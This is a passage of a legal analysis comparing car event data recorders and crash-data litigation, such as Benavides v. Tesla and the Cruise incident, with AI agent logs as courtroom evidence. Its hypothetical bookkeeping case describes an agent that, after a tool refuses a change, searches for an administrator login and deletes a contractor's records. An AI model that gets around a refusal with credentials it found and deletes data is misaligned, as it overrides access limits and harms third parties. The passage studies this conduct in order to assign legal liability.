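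In *Commonwealth v. Zimmermann* (2007), a driver appealed a conviction for homicide by negligent driving to the Massachusetts Appeals Court. The driver claimed to have been going 20 to 30 mph, but the EDR recorded 58 mph five seconds before the crash. The defense tried to exclude the data, but the court upheld its use because an expert had compared EDRs with other ways of measuring speed and found them reliable, and because the physical evidence matched the recording.

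*Easter v. State* (2015), from Maryland, was also a criminal appeal. The parties disputed whether data from the air bag module of the defendant's SUV was reliable enough to support an expert's testimony. The appeals court held that the trial judge had acted reasonably in accepting it.

The most careful examination of reliability came in the Delaware Superior Court's *State of Delaware v. Byard* (2018). The defendant, charged with assault and reckless driving after a one-car accident, asked the judge to exclude the EDR evidence unless the prosecution showed it was reliable. A former Ford engineer testified that published tests had found the recorders accurate to within 4% for speed and 10% for the change in velocity. The judge admitted the data and noted that no court appeared to have rejected such evidence when a party challenged it.

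The judge also relied on Part 563, which requires the recorded speed to be accurate to within 1 km/h. That is much stricter than 4% at highway speeds, but the rule covers the speed indicated by the car's own systems, while the tests compared the recorder with an independent measurement. A recorder can accurately store a reading that was already slightly wrong, for example because the wheels were slipping.

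These cases are strong authority, but four of the five were prosecutions in which the manufacturer was not on trial. In a dispute over an AI agent, the company that designed the log may well be a defendant, as GM was in *Bachman*. A judge would then have more reason to ask who had tested the log and whether the company had chosen what to leave out.

EDR data can also show what a manufacturer had the chance to know. In 2008 a Chevrolet Cobalt crashed in Michigan, killing two teenagers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the recorder showed that the ignition switch had slipped out of the "run" position, which disabled the air bags. The recorder's manufacturer sent GM a confidential analysis in May 2009, but GM didn't issue its recall of 2.6 million cars until 2014. A plaintiff injured in 2012 could use that analysis to argue that GM had the information three years earlier, which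 is much easier than arguing from agent transcripts nobody had opened.

### Who owns the data

State law came first. In 2004 California became the first state to require manufacturers to tell buyers about event data recorders, and it barred others from downloading the data without the owner's permission or a court order. Fourteen states had laws specific to the recorders by 2014, but the details differed. Arkansas, for instance, barred insurance companies from accessing the data.

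Congress passed a national rule in the Driver Privacy Act of 2015. EDR data belongs to the car's owner or, if the car is leased, to the lessee. Denning, a law professor, sets out five exceptions in *Obtaining and Admitting Evidence from a Vehicle's Black Box*. Someone else may retrieve the data:

- under an order from a court or an administrative authority;
- with the consent of the owner or lessee;
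- for a federal crash investigation, if the investigators don't disclose personal information;
- for an emergency medical response to a crash;
- for traffic safety research, again without disclosing personal information.

The Act protects the driver, so an injured pedestrian, who doesn't own the car, needs the owner's consent or a court order to get the data. In a lawsuit this is usually a modest obstacle, because the judge can order the download. A more practical danger is that someone will scrap the car before the data is downloaded.

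State courts have disagreed about whether police need a warrant to download EDR data, and ownership of the data doesn't settle the question. The Florida Department of Law Enforcement's *Florida Case Law Update 17-03* (2017) summarizes *State v. Worsham*, in which police downloaded the data from an impounded car without a warrant after a crash that killed the defendant's passenger. A Florida appeals court held that this violated the defendant's constitutional rights. According to Denning, the court reasoned that drivers can reasonably expect the data to stay private because it is hidden from the public and hard to extract.

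A California court reached the opposite conclusion in *People v. Diaz* (2013), where police had downloaded the data more than a year after a fatal crash. It reasoned that anyone on the road could have observed the car's speed and brake lights, so the recorder had captured nothing private.

The California reasoning would be hard to extend to an agent log, since no passer-by can see what Jones typed or what the agent wrote about looking for a login. But both decisions concern limits on the government, so neither would stop the contractor from seeking the log in a civil suit. *Worsham* shows that a court can exclude an accurate record because of how someone obtained it.

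### Recorders that show who was driving

When a car can drive itself for part of a journey, the first question after a crash is whether the person or the system was in control, and an ordinary EDR may not show this. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that take over driving within a lane, requires a separate recorder called a data storage system for automated driving. Germany introduced a similar requirement in 2017 under section 63a of its Road Traffic Act. The EU has also required ordinary EDRs in all new cars since July 2024.

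| Rule | What the recorder stores | How long | Who can get the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 563 | Speed, braking and other fields around a crash | Permanently if an air bag deploys | The owner, and others under the five exceptions |
| EU rules on EDRs | Similar data, plus the state of safety systems, but nothing that identifies the car or its owner | Permanently if an air bag deploys | National authorities, for accident research and analysis |
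| UN Regulation 157 | Each time the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency maneuver, fails or detects a collision, with the date and time | Until newer entries replace it; about 2,500 entries, meant to cover six months | Left to national law |
| German section 63a | Position and time whenever control changes, the system asks the driver to take over, or a fault occurs | Six months, or three years after an accident | Traffic authorities, and third parties who need it for a legal claim |

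The German rule is the most useful to an injured person. If an automated car was involved in an accident, its registered keeper must arrange for third parties to receive the data they need to make or defend a claim. The extended three-year retention period may end before the ordinary German time limit for suing, which is also three years but normally runs from the end of the year in which the victim learned of the claim. Someone injured in February 2026 could typically sue until the end of 2029, but if the retention period runs from the crash, the data would be due for deletion in February 2029.

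Section 63a also covers very little data. The data can show that the system was driving at 14:32 at a certain place, but not how fast the car was going or what its sensors detected. The section left it to later regulations to specify whether the data must be stored in the car or on the manufacturer's servers.

The EU's recorders hold far more data than the German record, but the rules restrict its use. Authorities may receive the data only for accident research and analysis, and the recorder may not store the last four digits of the vehicle identification number. These restrictions protect drivers from surveillance, but they also leave an injured person without a right to the data under the EDR rules, and it isn't clear how far a civil court could use it. A European victim may therefore have a better claim to the German record than to the more detailed EU record from the same car.

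The US has no equivalent of the UN recorder. An engineering group asked NHTSA to adopt a standard for one, but NHTSA declined in May 2026 because the request went beyond what the agency had proposed. NHTSA noted that an international agreement might later require it to consider such a standard.

These records of control are probably a better model for agent logs than the EDR. The most important moments in the bookkeeping case are when control passed between Jones and the agent. Regulation 157 requires an entry both when the system asks the driver to take over and when the driver does. An agent log built on the same principle would record when the approval box opened and why, which entry 5 does not.

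### How far does the comparison with agents hold?

Part 563 lists the data fields and specifies the range and accuracy of each, so if an EDR has no brake data, an expert knows that something went wrong. A gap in an agent log is much harder to spot. If the bookkeeping log lacked entry 3, nobody would suspect that a refused call was missing.

Fixed fields would be harder to design for agents than for cars, because one agent may delete files and another may book flights. But most actions have a time, an account, a request and a result, and many have an approval, so a short list of compulsory fields seems feasible. It would not capture everything, just as an EDR doesn't record why a driver braked.

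A defined trigger may be the most important thing an agent log lacks. In a car, the jolt of a crash makes the recorder save the evidence before anyone has called a lawyer. Deleting the contractor's records produced an ordinary success message, so nothing prompted the software to treat entry 7 differently from any other entry, and the whole log would expire on its usual schedule.

A developer could set the software to save the whole run after certain triggers, such as any mass deletion, any payment above a set amount, or any use of a login the agent found for itself. These triggers would miss some harms, as the EDR's trigger does. Two commenters told NHTSA that a car can hit a pedestrian without changing speed enough to trigger the recorder. Similarly, an agent that sends a client's file to the wrong address might not trigger a save.

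The period before the trigger also matters. The whole bookkeeping log covers 71 seconds, so it would be easy to save. But no recording of the run would show who put the administrator login in the shared folder, because that happened earlier, perhaps months earlier.

A car's owner generally has the EDR and owns its data, though some cars now also send data to the manufacturer. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is the deployer, who may have only part of the record. Even having the whole device may not be enough to interpret the data. In *Bachman*, the plaintiff's side had the car but still needed GM's documents to make sense of the data.

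The comparison helps the contractor less than it first appears to. Like the pedestrian, the contractor has to get the record from someone else in either case, but the pedestrian knows where to look and has only one device to ask for.

No US rule like Part 563 sets the contents or accuracy of a general-purpose agent's log, but that wouldn't necessarily keep the log out of court. Courts admitted EDR data in *Bachman*, *Matos* and *Zimmermann* before Part 563 took effect in 2012, and the *Bachman* court treated the lack of a uniform standard as irrelevant.

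Those courts did have evidence from tests in which engineers crashed cars fitted with recorders and compared the recorded data with readings from other instruments. Someone could test agent logs in a similar way by running thousands of tasks on a monitored server and counting how often the log omitted an action or put events in the wrong order. Without a published error rate from such tests, an expert for the contractor would have much less to offer than the Ford engineer had in *Byard*.

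Agent logs are in some ways easier to read than data from event data recorders. The recorder in *Bachman* stored its data in hexadecimal code, while much of an agent's transcript is plain text that a juror could read. But no commercial tool can open a reasoning trace that only the provider can decrypt, and an expert may need the developer's documentation to know what a label means or which entries a person wrote.

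The person using the tool also needs training. Williams warns that the defense can easily challenge a crash report if nobody has analyzed the data properly, and complains that police departments buy the equipment without paying for the training. In one of the cases discussed in *Byard*, an Arizona court relied partly on the expert's certificate in downloading and analyzing EDR data. There is no equally established qualification for analyzing agent logs, so each side's expert would probably argue that the other doesn't understand the software.

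## What happened when the manufacturer held the driver-assistance data?

An EDR stays in the wrecked car, where a court can order someone to read it. Data from driver-assistance systems often also goes to the manufacturer, which may be the defendant after a crash. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal lawsuit in Miami over a fatal crash, the most important record of the crash had reached Tesla's servers within minutes, but Tesla maintained throughout discovery that it had never received it.

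### The crash and the snapshot

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance features. Autopilot steers within a lane and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road. McGee dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing near it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

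The car's computer packed camera video, sensor readings and other data into a single file, called a snapshot. Electrek (2025), drawing on the trial transcript, reports that the car uploaded the file to Tesla's server within about three minutes of the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the server automatically confirmed receipt and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. A file marked for deletion usually stays on the chip until new data overwrites it.

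About two months later, David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service center. One of Tesla's lawyers had arranged the meeting. A technician copied some data onto Riso's thumb drive and said the data was corrupted. The snapshot was on the other computer, the Autopilot unit. The technician later testified to never having switched that unit on, but Tesla withdrew the testimony after finding evidence against it. Switching on the unit could have started a software update and overwritten the snapshot.

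The discovery dispute began in May 2023, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). The plaintiffs asked for the crash data and an augmented video, which Tesla reconstructs from a snapshot to show what the car detected and how it responded. Tesla found video from the front camera and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot, and concluded the car had never sent one. At a hearing in May 2024, it told the court it had no more log data to produce.

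In August 2024 the plaintiffs got the two computers back from the Highway Patrol, which still had them five years after the crash. They hired a hacker, known online as greentheonly, who recovers data from damaged Teslas. Tesla suggested powering up the Autopilot unit to see what was on it. Greentheonly objected, telling Thadani and Siddiqui that someone who wanted to destroy the evidence would advise exactly that.

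The two sides eventually agreed to let greentheonly work from a forensic copy, which preserves deleted files. That October, greentheonly found the key data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Greentheonly did not testify at trial, where Alan Moore, a forensic engineer, appeared as the plaintiffs' expert.

### What the data showed

The plaintiffs' team used the snapshot to make its own augmented video for the jury. In it, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and then a pedestrian about 116 feet away. The plaintiffs also said that, according to other log data, the radar detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet. At 62 mph, or about 91 feet a second, these distances correspond to the approximate times below. The two exact times come from the same court's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

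| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 66 seconds | The car displays an alert that cruise control will not brake while McGee presses the accelerator |
| About 3.8 seconds | Radar detects the Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs |
| About 1.9 seconds | The car detects a vehicle |
| 1.65 seconds | Autopilot shuts off with a visual alert and gives no reason |
| About 1.3 seconds | The car detects a pedestrian |

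The car never sounded an alarm about the obstacles or applied its emergency brakes. Hard braking from 62 mph takes roughly 160 feet on a dry road, so the car might just have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as it detected the vehicle at 170 feet. If the plaintiffs were right about the radar, the car had about two more seconds, perhaps enough for McGee to respond to an alarm.

But a car that detects an object may not be designed to brake for it. Tesla said that its emergency braking responded only to objects in the car's lane, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have braked for a vehicle parked off the road. Moore conceded that he had never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have activated.

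The data about McGee's driving helped Tesla. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, and McGee had pressed the accelerator to go faster. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that pressing the accelerator overrode the car's safety features and made McGee the sole cause of the crash. McGee had also told the 911 operator, "I dropped my phone", and admitted that a driver who was watching the road could have stopped.

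The override was only partial, though. Both sides agreed that Autopilot stayed on unless the driver pressed the accelerator by more than 20%, and that McGee had not done so. They disagreed about whether pressing it at all had disabled the automatic braking. They had the same data, but its meaning depended on how Tesla had designed the software.

Accounts of how many warnings the driver, McGee, received also differed. Tesla's motion counted an audible alert and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds before the crash. The court had earlier recorded as undisputed that, after the alert about braking, McGee received only one more alert before the crash, when Autopilot shut off. Both accounts can be right if the remaining warnings came in the nine seconds before the braking alert. Tesla's count would then be accurate but would give a misleading impression of the last minute.

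Tesla also had three months of records of how McGee used the car. When a driver ignored repeated warnings to pay attention, Autopilot shut off, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts, including one on the final drive. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that a driver could turn Autopilot back on by shifting into park and then drive, as McGee often did. One of the plaintiffs' experts argued that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculation, but the judge let the jury hear it.

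These records are the case's closest parallel to Jones's 600 approvals. They show that the driver was careless, but also that the company's own software repeatedly detected the carelessness and responded only with a shutoff the driver could reverse in seconds.

### Tesla's explanation and the judge's ruling

Tesla attributed the failed search to its filing system. When a snapshot arrives, the system normally lists it under the number of the car's Autopilot computer. It then splits the snapshot into separate files and lists those under the number of the trip. Tesla searched both indexes, found nothing and concluded that the car had sent nothing. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper.

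That explains why the search failed, but not why the index entries were missing. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, testimony from the Autopilot team indicated that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. Law360 reported that David Shoemaker, the team's manager, thought the loss was probably an accident but could not say how or why it happened. Tesla admitted that it had possessed the data from the start of discovery.

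The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. In April 2025 Bloom refused both requests. Bloom was "not persuaded that Tesla willfully withheld information", but called its conduct a "negligent failure" and ordered the company to reimburse the plaintiffs' legal and expert costs related to the snapshot and the video. Tesla had already paid at least part of those costs.

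Another reason Bloom refused the harsher penalties was that the plaintiffs by then had all the data they had asked for, and the trial was still three months away. Tesla's mistake had delayed them and cost them money, but the evidence had survived in a police storeroom, on a chip that nobody had fully overwritten.

The ruling doesn't mean Bloom found every detail of Tesla's account convincing. Proving bad faith requires strong evidence, and in a case like this most of the evidence about who deleted what is on the defendant's servers. Plaintiffs may be able to prove that a file existed without finding out why it went missing.

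A Florida state judge was much harsher on Tesla in another fatal-crash lawsuit, where the dispute was about test reports rather than driver-assistance data. According to CleanTechnica (2025), the judge held in October 2025 that Tesla had failed to comply with two discovery orders from 2023, either willfully or with "deliberate disregard". Tesla had handed over 123,000 pages four days before the sanctions hearing, and Electrek reports that the judge called them "virtually useless". Tesla's witness had testified that the reports were easy to find by clicking on links. In *Benavides*, there was at least evidence that Tesla had searched for the file and failed to find it.

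### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and 67% on McGee, who had settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. According to CarComplaints.com's *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla owed the Benavides estate $19.47 million in compensation and Angulo $23.1 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages for the two to share, for a total of $242.57 million. The jury had valued the losses at $129 million, and the compensation was 33% of that, so McGee's share of the fault reduced what Tesla owed.

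It mattered a great deal that the victims were bystanders. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that a driver who was 67% at fault would have recovered nothing in most states. Logs that prove a driver's carelessness are therefore a much better defense against the driver's claim than against a pedestrian's. The contractor in the bookkeeping case is in the pedestrian's position, because Jones's click can't eliminate the contractor's entitlement, although it can shift much of the bill from the developer to the firm.

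In its motion, Tesla complained that the dispute over the data had unfairly influenced the jury. It said Bloom had ruled the handling of the data irrelevant to punitive damages, but still let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, later told the press that the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Tesla's objection has some merit, since losing a file in 2019 can't make a car's design more dangerous. But a company that believes its record is damaging has a motive to lose it, which is why courts sometimes allow this kind of argument.

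Smith told the jury that Tesla would never have hidden the data because it was "amazingly helpful" to the defense. If Smith was right, Tesla badly hurt its own case by failing to find the data, which it could have presented from the start as evidence of McGee's inattention.

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla on July 9, lists the appeal as pending.

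The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief on the same day asking the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court applied that limit to the compensation Tesla actually owes, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million.

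Tesla's best authority against any punitive damages is probably *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court barred another family from seeking them over a fatal Autopilot crash. Bloom distinguished *Banner* because that case appeared to lack evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it. Tesla says the evidence in the two cases was essentially the same.

### When the record helps the manufacturer

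Driver-assistance data often supports the company. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* covers a Texas crash in which a Model 3 hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. McGee also overrode Autopilot, but he never pressed the accelerator as far as 20%.

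In January 2021 NHTSA rejected a petition to investigate claims that Teslas accelerated on their own. It concluded that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal in every crash for which it had data. A driver can object that the log records a signal from the pedal's sensor, not the movement of a foot, much as Bachman objected that the faulty air bag module had also recorded the crash. NHTSA addressed this objection by looking for faults in the pedals, motor controls and brakes, and found no evidence that any had contributed to the crashes.

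The plaintiffs in *Benavides* accepted most of the recorded facts and argued about what a safer car would have done, so they did not have to attack the log's accuracy. Judge Bloom granted only part of each side's request to exclude the other's experts. For a plaintiff facing bad facts about the driver, arguing about the design is probably more promising than claiming that the log is wrong.

Gaps in the record can help the manufacturer too. Tesla won the first US trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in California in October 2023. It argued that the driver had been drinking and that it wasn't clear whether Autopilot was on. The plaintiffs had the burden of proof, so uncertainty on that point favored Tesla.

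The company can also choose when to disclose what the data shows. A Tesla crash killed two men in Spring, Texas, in April 2021. Within two days, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced that the logs recovered so far showed Autopilot had not been enabled. The NTSB later blamed speed and the driver's intoxication, so his announcement doesn't seem to have misled anyone about the cause. But the Benavides family waited more than five years for data that was at least as important to them.

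### What regulators and the public could see

Regulators also depend on the manufacturer for this data. Since June 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes if driver assistance or automated driving was on within 30 seconds of impact. NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to keep some fields confidential. Tesla has routinely done so, and NHTSA has blacked out the crash description, the software version and the field showing whether the car was on a road the system was designed for.

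The *Washington Post* sued NHTSA for the missing details. In 2025 Tesla asked the judge to keep them secret, arguing that competitors could use them to assess each version of its software. That concern is legitimate, especially for the software version, but it seems a weaker reason to treat a description of how a crash happened as a trade secret.

The redactions matter in court because judges generally admit evidence of earlier accidents only if they were substantially similar to the one in the case, and a lawyer who can't see how a crash happened will struggle to show that it was similar. In *Benavides*, Judge Bloom at first excluded two groups of earlier crashes because the plaintiffs had not shown that they were similar enough. She later admitted those that Tesla had reported to NHTSA, but only as evidence of what Tesla knew, and Tesla is challenging that decision.

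Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned mostly by General Motors, gave an incomplete account of one crash. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing them into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian and stopped, then dragged them about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Cruise had video of the whole event. The next day, its staff played it to regulators but did not mention the dragging. They said they had meant to let regulators see the dragging for themselves, but a poor internet connection kept some from seeing the video properly. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

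A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, but did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive them. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles, October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers |
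| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice, November 2024 | $500,000, under an agreement to defer prosecution |

The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company of Cruise's size. Losing the permits was far more serious because it stopped the business. General Motors ended funding for the robotaxi service in December 2024, citing the time and money it would need and growing competition.

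Cruise's reports accurately described the first impact, for which another driver was mainly to blame, but omitted the part of the accident that Cruise's own software had caused. An AI developer that summarizes a long transcript for a regulator could do the same thing without writing a false sentence. For example, it could report that an agent deleted records after an employee clicked "Approve" but leave out that the agent had gone looking for a login. Regulators should therefore ask for the transcript along with the summary, and check that they can open the transcript.

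### Agents on a developer's servers

The contractor in the bookkeeping case would depend on the developer's search of its own systems, just as the Benavides family depended on Tesla's. If the developer files transcripts by customer account and session number, the contractor, who was never a customer, would have neither. A good-faith search under the wrong number could find nothing. *Benavides* suggests that a plaintiff should ask which indexes the company searched, whether it searched the underlying storage, and whether it keeps a record of deletions.

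Tesla's confirmation message was valuable because it proved the snapshot had arrived. An agent's run can leave similar traces with other companies. The bookkeeping firm might have a session number, a usage bill or an error message from the developer's server. Any of these could contradict a developer's claim that it had no record of the run, though none would show what the agent did.

Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports a lawyer's advice to keep the wrecked car until someone has secured its data. The contractor would have nothing similar to keep if the agent ran entirely on the developer's servers. A court would be reluctant to let the contractor's expert copy a server that also holds thousands of other customers' data, so the contractor would probably have to rely on the developer's staff to recover a deleted transcript.

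An agent that runs on the firm's laptop is closer to the Tesla, because an expert could copy the laptop's disk and look for deleted files. The hosting company's log would survive in either case, but it would not include entry 3.

Even a car may not provide a second copy for much longer. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has tightened access to its crash data and that the same recovery would be impossible if the accident happened today. Tighter access can protect drivers' privacy and keep out thieves, but it also leaves only the manufacturer able to check its own account, a problem that encrypted reasoning traces also present.

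The contractor would also have less time to obtain the records. The Benavides plaintiffs first asked for the crash data four years after the accident and recovered the snapshot after five and a half. A transcript scheduled for deletion after 30 days would have been gone long before their first request.

The contractor is better off than McGee in one respect, because the bookkeeping firm can export its transcripts, while McGee, an individual driver, probably had no practical way to keep a copy of the snapshot. If the firm expects the developer to blame Jones, it has a good reason to save the record of everything that happened before the click, but much less reason to save the file that shows who left the administrator login in the shared folder.

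## Would a court admit an agent's log?

Suppose the bookkeeping firm saved the whole log and the contractor, suing in federal court, now has it. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge would probably admit most of it without much trouble. The harder arguments concern entry 3, the reasoning trace, and anything an AI system writes about the log afterwards.

### Relevance

Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. All seven entries are relevant by that standard. But Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value, and the developer would cite it against entry 3. A juror who reads "Look for a login that works there" may take it as a confession of bad intent, though nobody knows whether the agent had anything like an intention. The contractor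 would reply that entries 4 and 6 record the agent doing what entry 3 describes. A judge would probably admit the entry and tell the jury to be careful with it.

The firm might prefer to show the jury only entries 5 to 7, which start with Jones's click. Rule 106 lets the other side insist on including any other part of the log that the jury should in fairness consider at the same time, so the contractor could probably add entries 3 and 4.

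### Authentication

To authenticate the log, the contractor needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is the record of this run. The standard is low. The firm's IT manager could identify the file, or the contractor could point to a session number that matches the developer's bill. Many courts also treat the opposing party's production of a document in discovery as evidence that it is authentic.

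Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can also authenticate a record by describing the system that made it and showing that the system "produces an accurate result". Since December 2017, parties have been able to submit a written certificate from a qualified person instead of calling a live witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system, such as the hosting company's server log. Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data, which experts usually verify with a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing one character produces a different hash, so matching hashes show that the copy is exact.

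A matching hash doesn't show that the original was honest. If someone at the firm removed a line on Tuesday and an expert copied the file on Wednesday, the hashes would still match. A certificate under Rule 902(13) has limits too. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, cites the official note to that rule, which leaves the other side free to object that the information is unreliable. (Furman is the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules.)

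Courts have said little about Rule 901(b)(9). *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the *Texas Law Review*, reports that a search of two legal databases found only 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 1, 2026 that discussed authentication under the rule. Twelve were civil and seven were criminal. The evidence was admissible or potentially admissible in 12 of the 19.

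Only two of the 19 opinions involved a party that had actually used the rule to offer its evidence. In ten of the other 17, the court considered the evidence admissible or potentially admissible anyway, and 13 of the 19 mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge. The contractor would therefore probably do better to find someone who knows the agent software than to rely on this rule alone. The sample is small, though, and the essay acknowledges that many rulings never appear in a written opinion.

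Only one of the 19 cases, *United States v. Gogic* (2025), involved AI. Prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages from an encrypted platform, which AI had allegedly decrypted and organized. The judge refused to admit them all in advance because the certificate did nothing to establish their origins or reliability. In *Magee v. Noe* (2023), a Mississippi federal court refused to treat data on a UPS truck's movements as self-authenticating because the certificates didn't address the system's accuracy. A certificate for an agent's log should therefore state that the copy is true and also explain how the software writes entries and who can change them.

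Both rulings mix the question of whether a record is genuine with the question of whether it is accurate. A genuine log can contain errors. Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, wants to repeal Rule 901(b)(9) because it puts a test of accuracy in a rule about authenticity. The essay agrees that the test is in the wrong place but recommends keeping it for now, because it may be the only check on some computer records that reach a jury without an expert witness.

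Forgery is a more obvious worry, because most of an agent's log is plain text and a language model could write a convincing fake in minutes. Furman's committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) for such cases. A party alleging an AI forgery would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual.

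The committee has not proposed this rule, partly because the problem still seems rare in court. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey, only 15 had encountered a claim that evidence was a deepfake. The draft covers only forgeries made with generative AI. If someone at the firm deleted a line of the log by hand, the ordinary low standard would apply, even though the deletion would harm the contractor just as much.

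### Why machine output isn't hearsay

Judges exclude hearsay unless an exception applies, but Rule 801 limits hearsay to statements by a person. Two appeals court decisions explain how that limit applies to machines.

In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), border agents arrested a man who said he was still on the Mexican side. Prosecutors used a Google Earth image with a digital tack north of the border, at coordinates an agent had recorded. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held that the tack was not hearsay. The program had placed it automatically after someone typed in the coordinates, so no person had made the assertion. The tack would have been hearsay if a person had placed and labeled it by hand. The court treated the risk of malfunction or tampering as a matter for authentication.

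In *United States v. Washington* (2007), three technicians had run a driver's blood samples through laboratory machines, but only the laboratory's director testified. A majority of the Fourth Circuit held that the raw data came from the machines and was not a statement by the technicians, who had no knowledge of their own that the blood contained drugs. The dissenting judge thought the results depended on the technicians' work and that the defense should have been able to question them. California's Supreme Court followed the majority's approach for red-light cameras in *People v. Goldsmith* (2014).

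Most of the bookkeeping log fits these cases.

| Entry | Where the content came from | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Permissions | Someone at the firm | Not hearsay, because a rule makes no claim of fact |
| 2. Instruction | Jones | Not hearsay, for the same reason |
| 3. Reasoning trace | The model | Not hearsay as Rule 801 now stands, but open to argument |
| 4. File listing | Software, though people chose the file names | The list is not hearsay; a file name might be |
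| 5. Approval | Jones clicked and software recorded it | Not hearsay, because the click gave permission |
| 6. Delete call | The model | Not hearsay, because it is a command |
| 7. Server reply | The hosting company's server | Not hearsay |

Entry 2 would raise a hearsay problem if Jones had written, "The archive is only a spare copy, so delete it." The firm could not use that sentence to prove that the archive was a spare copy, but the contractor could use it against the firm, because an employee's statement about the job doesn't count as hearsay when the employer's opponent offers it.

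### Can a reasoning trace testify?

The hearsay rule, read literally, does not cover entry 3 because no person wrote it, but the two leading cases are not a very good guide to it. An engineer can test a mapping program with a known location, and a chemist can test a blood analyzer with a sample of known strength. Nobody has a comparable test for "The archive looks like a second copy of the same invoices." If Jones had said it, a lawyer could ask Jones what he or she had looked at and whether that included opening any of the files. A lawyer could ask the model the same questions, but its answers would be new text rather than a recollection of the first run.

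Much depends on what the contractor wants to prove. To show that the model wrote about finding a login before it searched the folder, the contractor only has to show that the words were there at 09:00:31. To show that the invoice tool really refused the change, the contractor needs the jury to believe the words. Since the log doesn't contain the refused call, the contractor should look for the invoice tool's own records before relying on the model's account. (Whether a trace reveals the real reason for an action is a separate question about accuracy.)

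Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that the courts' approach leaves a gap. Some machines, such as email servers, only pass on what a person said, but others produce claims of their own. A jury that accepts such a claim is relying on the machine's credibility, much as it relies on a witness's. Roth lists ways machines can mislead a jury, including deliberately deceptive design, ambiguous output, bad data and careless operation.

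She proposes safeguards such as access to the program before trial, disclosure of its earlier outputs and the right to impeach it with inconsistent ones. She doesn't simply apply the hearsay rule, because an oath and cross-examination do little to test software. Disclosure would help the contractor most if it covered the traces from other runs in which a tool refused a request. If the same model usually wrote "Ask the user" at that point, entry 3 would look like an unusual failure, but if it often wrote "Look for a login", the case against the design would be much stronger.

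Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would expand the hearsay rule to cover AI statements and use the existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit. In the abstract of his forthcoming article, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he argues that existing rules deal well enough with experts and forgeries, but that no rule squarely stops an ordinary witness from testifying that ChatGPT had identified the culprit.

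A court might admit much of Entry 3 under that approach. It could apply the exception for statements of intention to the plan to find a login, and the exception for descriptions of an event made immediately afterward to the refusal. The sentence about the archive is an opinion and would be harder to fit into an exception.

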